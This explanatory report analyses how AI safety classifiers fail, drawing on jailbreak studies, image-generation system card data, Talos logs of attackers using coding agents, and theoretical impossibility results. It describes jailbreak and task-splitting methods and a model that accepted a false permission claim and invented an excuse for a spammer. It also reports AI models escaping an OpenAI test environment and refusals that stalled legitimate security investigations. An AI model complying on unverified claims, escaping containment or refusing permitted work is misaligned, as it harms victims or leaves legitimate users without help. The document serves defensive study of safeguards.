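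The comparison is somewhat unfair to the products, because some of their makers designed them to detect manipulation rather than harmful subjects. The researchers replied that a company using such a filter would face both problems. The objection applies less to Llama Guard, which Meta built to judge content. The researchers tested a recent version only on plain prompts, and it did worse than every general model. The best specialised product was Nvidia's NeMo, which passes the prompt to a general model. These results support Wei and colleagues' 2023 argument that a filter needs to be about as capable as the chatbot, although the researchers could not test the classifiers that Anthropic and other leading companies use privately.

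In BELLS, chatbots also often answered prompts that they classified as harmful when asked separately, or refused prompts that they classified as harmless. Responses conflicted with classifications on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. So a company might catch some jailbreaks by having the same model classify each prompt separately, without using a more capable one.

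A commenter on the post pointed out that a chatbot that also monitors itself needs roughly twice the computation, which matters a lot when a company checks every query. The researchers thought the extra safety could be worth it in critical uses. Anthropic's cascade, which uses a probe to select which exchanges get a full check, has since made this objection much weaker.

### A harmless-looking prompt with a harmful result

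In June 2026, the security company Mindgard announced that it had made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images without asking for them. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's report, says that Mindgard slightly changed a widely known prompt and used it on GPT-5.4. Some of the images showed severe injuries or hinted at sexual crimes. Peter Garraghan, the company's founder, called the prompt completely innocent and was especially concerned that the model had generated the violent content by itself.

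A prompt filter can detect little here because the words describe nothing forbidden. A check on the finished picture should do much better, because the picture is gruesome whatever the user typed. OpenAI had both kinds of check, but neither stopped these images, as Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) points out.

OpenAI told the BBC that it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of prompt, and that it combines automatic moderation with human review. Mindgard said it then found other ways around the new restrictions. The finding shows that both checks can fail on the same image, but neither account gives a success rate. Mindgard later got similar pictures from Grok with a simple prompt, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Grok's terms of service warn users that suggestive input may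 lead to sexual or violent output.

OpenAI had compared the two checks two months earlier. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company generated images from prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. An automatic grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was used as the verdict. OpenAI then tested whether each check would have caught the images that broke its rules. The "thinking" mode works through the request before drawing.

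| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking images | 685 | 464 |
| Both checks caught it | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Only the image check caught it | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Only the prompt check caught it | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Neither caught it | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the prompt check alone would have let through 156 forbidden images, the image check alone 87, and the two together 27. Each check caught images that the other missed, which is unusually direct evidence for screening responses alongside prompts.

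If the checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 images (12.7% × 22.8%), not far below the actual 27. Their failures are probably less independent against an attacker trying to beat both checks at once, because the attacker will keep looking until they find something like those 27.

The prompt check did much worse in thinking mode, where it caught fewer than half of the forbidden images. OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and only 6.7% of its images were forbidden, compared with 22% in standard mode. The model probably handled the most blatant requests itself, which left the checks with harder cases. In both modes, just under 0.9% of all generated images were forbidden and went undetected.

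The need for outside checks also varies by subject. In a new test for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the larger of two new models drew a safe picture for 90.4% of the political prompts, and the checks blocked most of the rest. For sexual prompts, it drew a safe picture for only 10.4%, and the checks blocked 89.1%. Across all subjects, users would have seen an unsafe picture for 1.09% of these deliberately difficult prompts. The rate for the older Images 2.0 was 1.64%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

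### A disguised response

A harmful picture is hard to disguise from a filter that scans the image, but a harmful text answer can appear to be about something else. Anthropic therefore used one classifier to evaluate the prompt and response together, and its red-teaming results were consistent with an improvement.

In February 2026, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju published the most detailed attempt so far to locate such failures in several companies' models. They proposed that a request passes through four checkpoints. The first two check the prompt's wording and then its purpose, and the last two do the same for the response. They picked 81 harmful requests from four public collections and rewrote them with 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint. This gave 1,104 tests for each of three models, or 3,312 in all. Each test was a single message sent through the developer interface.

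Claude Sonnet 4 graded each response from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). The weighted score is the average grade divided by 3, so a response graded 2, which supplies most of what the user asked for, counts as two-thirds of a success. The table gives the share of responses that fully complied, followed by the weighted score.

| Target of the technique | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
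|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
| Wording of the prompt | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Purpose of the prompt | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Wording of the response | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| Purpose of the response | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Disguising the wording of a request barely helped, and disguising the spelling did slightly worse than asking plainly, since the models often recognised the trick. Disguising the purpose worked much better. GPT-5 then complied fully in only 7% of responses, but its weighted score was 62%. A partial answer counts for at most two-thirds in that score, so about nine in ten responses must have been at least partial answers. Over the whole study, 22.6% of responses were fully compliant and the weighted score was 52.7%.

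The study does not establish that checks on responses are the weakest part of a chatbot's defences, although the bottom two rows seem to show this. The techniques aimed at the response also disguised the purpose of the prompt, so their scores combine two effects. The effect of targeting the response as well as disguising the prompt also differed between models. It made almost no difference to Gemini's full compliance, which stayed at 33% or 34%, but raised GPT-5's from 7% to 61% or 47%, depending on the technique.

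Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also worked from outside the systems, so they inferred the checkpoints from the models' behaviour and could not observe whether a classifier had screened any given response. Only four of the 81 requests were about weapons and seven about hacking, while 19 were about hate speech. For most of the subjects tested, a company may rely on refusal training and have no specialised response classifier to defeat.

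The grading adds some uncertainty. Sonnet 4's grades matched human checks on 91 of 100 responses, but it was also one of the models under test. It received the category of harm instead of the original request, so it could not check whether a response fulfilled that request. A detailed response on the right subject might therefore have scored highly without being much use.

### A harmful project split into innocent questions

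Even an accurate classifier can miss a project split across several conversations if it judges only one at a time. Criminals now split projects this way. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group Talos, analyzes logs the group collected from computers where attackers were using AI programming tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the logs online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

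Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* (2026) reports that some cybercriminals divided their work among sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful. Its clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that the company Oasis Security analysed. The toolkit divided attacks among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective.

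Account-level monitoring has a better chance because weak evidence adds up across requests. As an invented example, suppose one user in 10,000 is running a criminal project, and a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as common from such people as from everyone else. One such request is almost no evidence of a criminal project. If each request counted as independent evidence, the chance that the user is a criminal would be about 0.6% after 10 requests, 25% after 20 and 95% after 30.

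In practice, evidence would accumulate more slowly, because security professionals make many similar requests. The calculation also assumes that the company can tell which requests come from the same person. Axios reported that some attackers appeared to be using stolen business accounts, so the earlier history on those accounts would be an innocent user's. A sudden change in an account's activity could still reveal the theft.

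### A false claim of permission

Attackers in the Talos logs usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Most did not need to split anything up, and Biasini found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers most often claimed to own the systems under attack, and that calling the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty was similarly effective. Some attackers set the claim to apply automatically to every session.

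One man was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses from several sources. The model first called his plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had no relationship with the company named in the emails. He then claimed that the recipients were his own former users. The model accepted this without checking and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also invented an innocent explanation for why the address lists carried other companies' names. The man had not offered this explanation, and his own records contradicted it.

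In another case, an inexperienced attacker used the model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model wrote the basic tool before objecting. A classifier that judged responses as they appeared might have stopped this earlier, if it covered the subject.

No classifier can verify from text alone that a user has permission, so that job falls to vetting of the kind Anthropic does for its less restricted models. An output classifier doesn't process a user's claim to have permission, so the claim can't affect its decision, whether true or false. An exchange classifier can take the claim into account, which should keep it from blocking some legitimate users but also gives liars a way to influence its decision.

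The logs are good evidence that simple claims work, but weaker evidence of how often they work. They come from attackers careless enough to expose them, and Biasini does not give the share of harmful requests that the models refused. For one operation, in which the attackers collected passwords and source code from 54 systems, the group recovered instruction files but no conversation, so nobody can tell whether the model ever refused. Cisco's commercial interest is another reason for caution, although Biasini was fairly sympathetic to the chatbot makers. He told Axios that models "are in a tough spot" because they must support people who look for security flaws for a living.

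### An open-weight model run without filters

When a model refused, its user could try another. Biasini describes an attacker who gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task without refusing.

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer cannot filter prompts, screen responses or suspend accounts. Only the refusal training remains, and the user can weaken that with further training. In the other five cases, the safeguard is present and might improve, but here the developer can improve only the model itself, before its release.

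A company that offers an open-weight model through its own website can surround it with the same classifiers as any other chatbot. This makes some incidents hard to interpret. In November 2026, the company Malbear Labs found that a jailbroken agent based on DeepSeek had spent two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company (Mascellino, 2026, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also offers the models as an online service. If the attackers used the service, a prompt filter or response screening could have interrupted them at many points, but if they ran the model themselves, its refusal training was the only safeguard.

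Unfiltered models also limit what a perfect classifier on a closed model could achieve, because it would deny an attacker only the help that the best unfiltered model could not give. That may be a lot if the closed model is much more capable, but very little if the attacker needs only routine programming.

### Delays and interrupted work

Screening a full response before showing it makes the user wait for the chatbot to finish writing, which screening a prompt does not. If a chatbot writes 60 tokens a second, for example, the user waits at least 10 seconds for a 600-token answer. Screening the response as it streams avoids most of this wait, but can cut the answer off partway through.

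Dhahbi and Thimmaraju mention a third option, in which the system discards a flagged answer and has the chatbot try again, up to a set number of times. This helps users whose harmless questions got awkwardly worded answers, but it is slower and gives a jailbreak more chances to succeed. If the classifier misses 1% of harmful answers, the chance that one gets through within five tries is about 5%.

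Interruptions do more damage when the model is working as an agent. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of an agent's steps, each independently. A 500-step task would then have a 39% chance of at least one interruption, though the same classifier would rarely interrupt a short chat. The interruption may also come when the agent has changed only some of the files it needs to change.

Security teams have run into this problem. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (2026) argues that an AI agent's refusals can slow or halt an investigation while the attacker is still active. A person can take over, but that takes time. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this problem the "safety penalty" and cites a July 2026 case in which the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in and its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence.

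The attackers in what appears to be the same incident were AI models that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment, as Biasini recounts. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of their safeguards for testing, so the defenders' AI was more restricted than the models attacking them.

Cisco Talos wants organisations to set their own limits and to be able to lift some temporarily. That would suit a hospital's security team, but it would give the same freedom to an attacker with a stolen business account, because vetting an organisation once does not verify each person who later uses its account.

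Scientists face a similar problem when a filter wrongly blocks their questions, as Anthropic's classifiers did with some questions about chemistry and biology. Response screening should in principle reduce this problem, because a frightening question often has a harmless answer. But it can only do so if the company lets more of the doubtful prompts through and relies on response screening to stop the harmful answers.

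### Text planted to trigger a refusal

A sensitive classifier also lets outsiders stop someone else's AI from completing a task. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware whose developers added text on a forbidden subject. If a security tool passes the file to a language model without marking it as untrusted, the model may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code.

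The trick works only against badly designed tools. It doesn't affect conventional scanners, which look for known patterns or watch what a program does. A tool could also treat a refusal as a warning sign and send the file to a person for review, since ordinary software rarely contains weapons instructions.

An output classifier is less exposed to this trick than a prompt filter or an exchange classifier, because it reads the planted text only if the chatbot repeats it.

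Defenders may be able to use the same trick. Euronews' *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?* (2026) raises the possibility of stopping an AI attacker by planting text about a subject it is not allowed to discuss. This could work if the attacker uses a commercial model with strict safeguards, but it would not work against an uncensored model. The planted text might also block the defending company's own AI tools.

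### What theory rules out

Two theoretical papers argue that some of these weaknesses have no complete solution, although several look like engineering problems that a better classifier might solve.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered a censor that judges a model's output by its meaning. If the model can write programs and follow complicated instructions, and the censor must classify every possible output correctly, the task is undecidable, meaning no procedure can always give the right answer, however much computing power it has. The reason is related to a well-known result in computer science that no general method can determine from a program's text what it will do.

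The theorem rules out only a censor that classifies every program correctly. A censor that blocked every program it could not verify as harmless would never let a harmful one through, but it would block many harmless ones. The theorem does not establish how small these two error rates can be on the outputs that people actually ask for.

The paper's second argument concerns harm assembled from harmless parts. If a user can break a forbidden task into permitted questions and knows how to put the answers together, a censor that checks each answer separately cannot prevent the harm without also blocking harmless answers that other people need. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that companies should treat this as a computer security problem, where controlling who has access matters as much as inspecting content.

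This second result depends less on unusual outputs than the first, and attackers do seem to work this way, judging by the Talos logs. But someone who can divide a weapons project into innocent steps, notice which answers are wrong and combine the rest already has much of the expertise that the chatbot would otherwise supply. Biasini found evidence of this in the logs, where novices could build malicious tools that technically worked but struggled to improve them, while skilled attackers achieved far more.

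In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) studied filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. They assumed, as modern cryptography does, that certain problems take a great deal of computation to solve. They proved that, for some models, an attacker can easily create harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They also identified a setting in which filtering the output is impractical for similar reasons. They concluded that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety by themselves.

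This makes the concern that Wei and colleagues raised about weak filters more precise. A linear probe is a partial exception, because it reads the chatbot's own activations and not just the text. The proof therefore does not directly apply to probes, but that does not show they are secure.

The proof also shows only that vulnerable models exist, so a given commercial chatbot may not be one of them. An attack that exists in principle may be hard to find for a particular chatbot, or may leave the chatbot too confused to be useful. Neither paper estimates how much time or skill an attacker would need, or how many flags the search would set off.

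Classifiers can change both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that it gets the account suspended. Suppose these are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for each attempt. The attacker would then have about a 1 in 11 chance of succeeding before being suspended. If a better classifier cut the chance of success per attempt to 1 in 10,000, that overall chance would fall to about 1 in 1,000, although a successful attack would still exist. An attacker could open more accounts, but each would take time or money and give the company more evidence.
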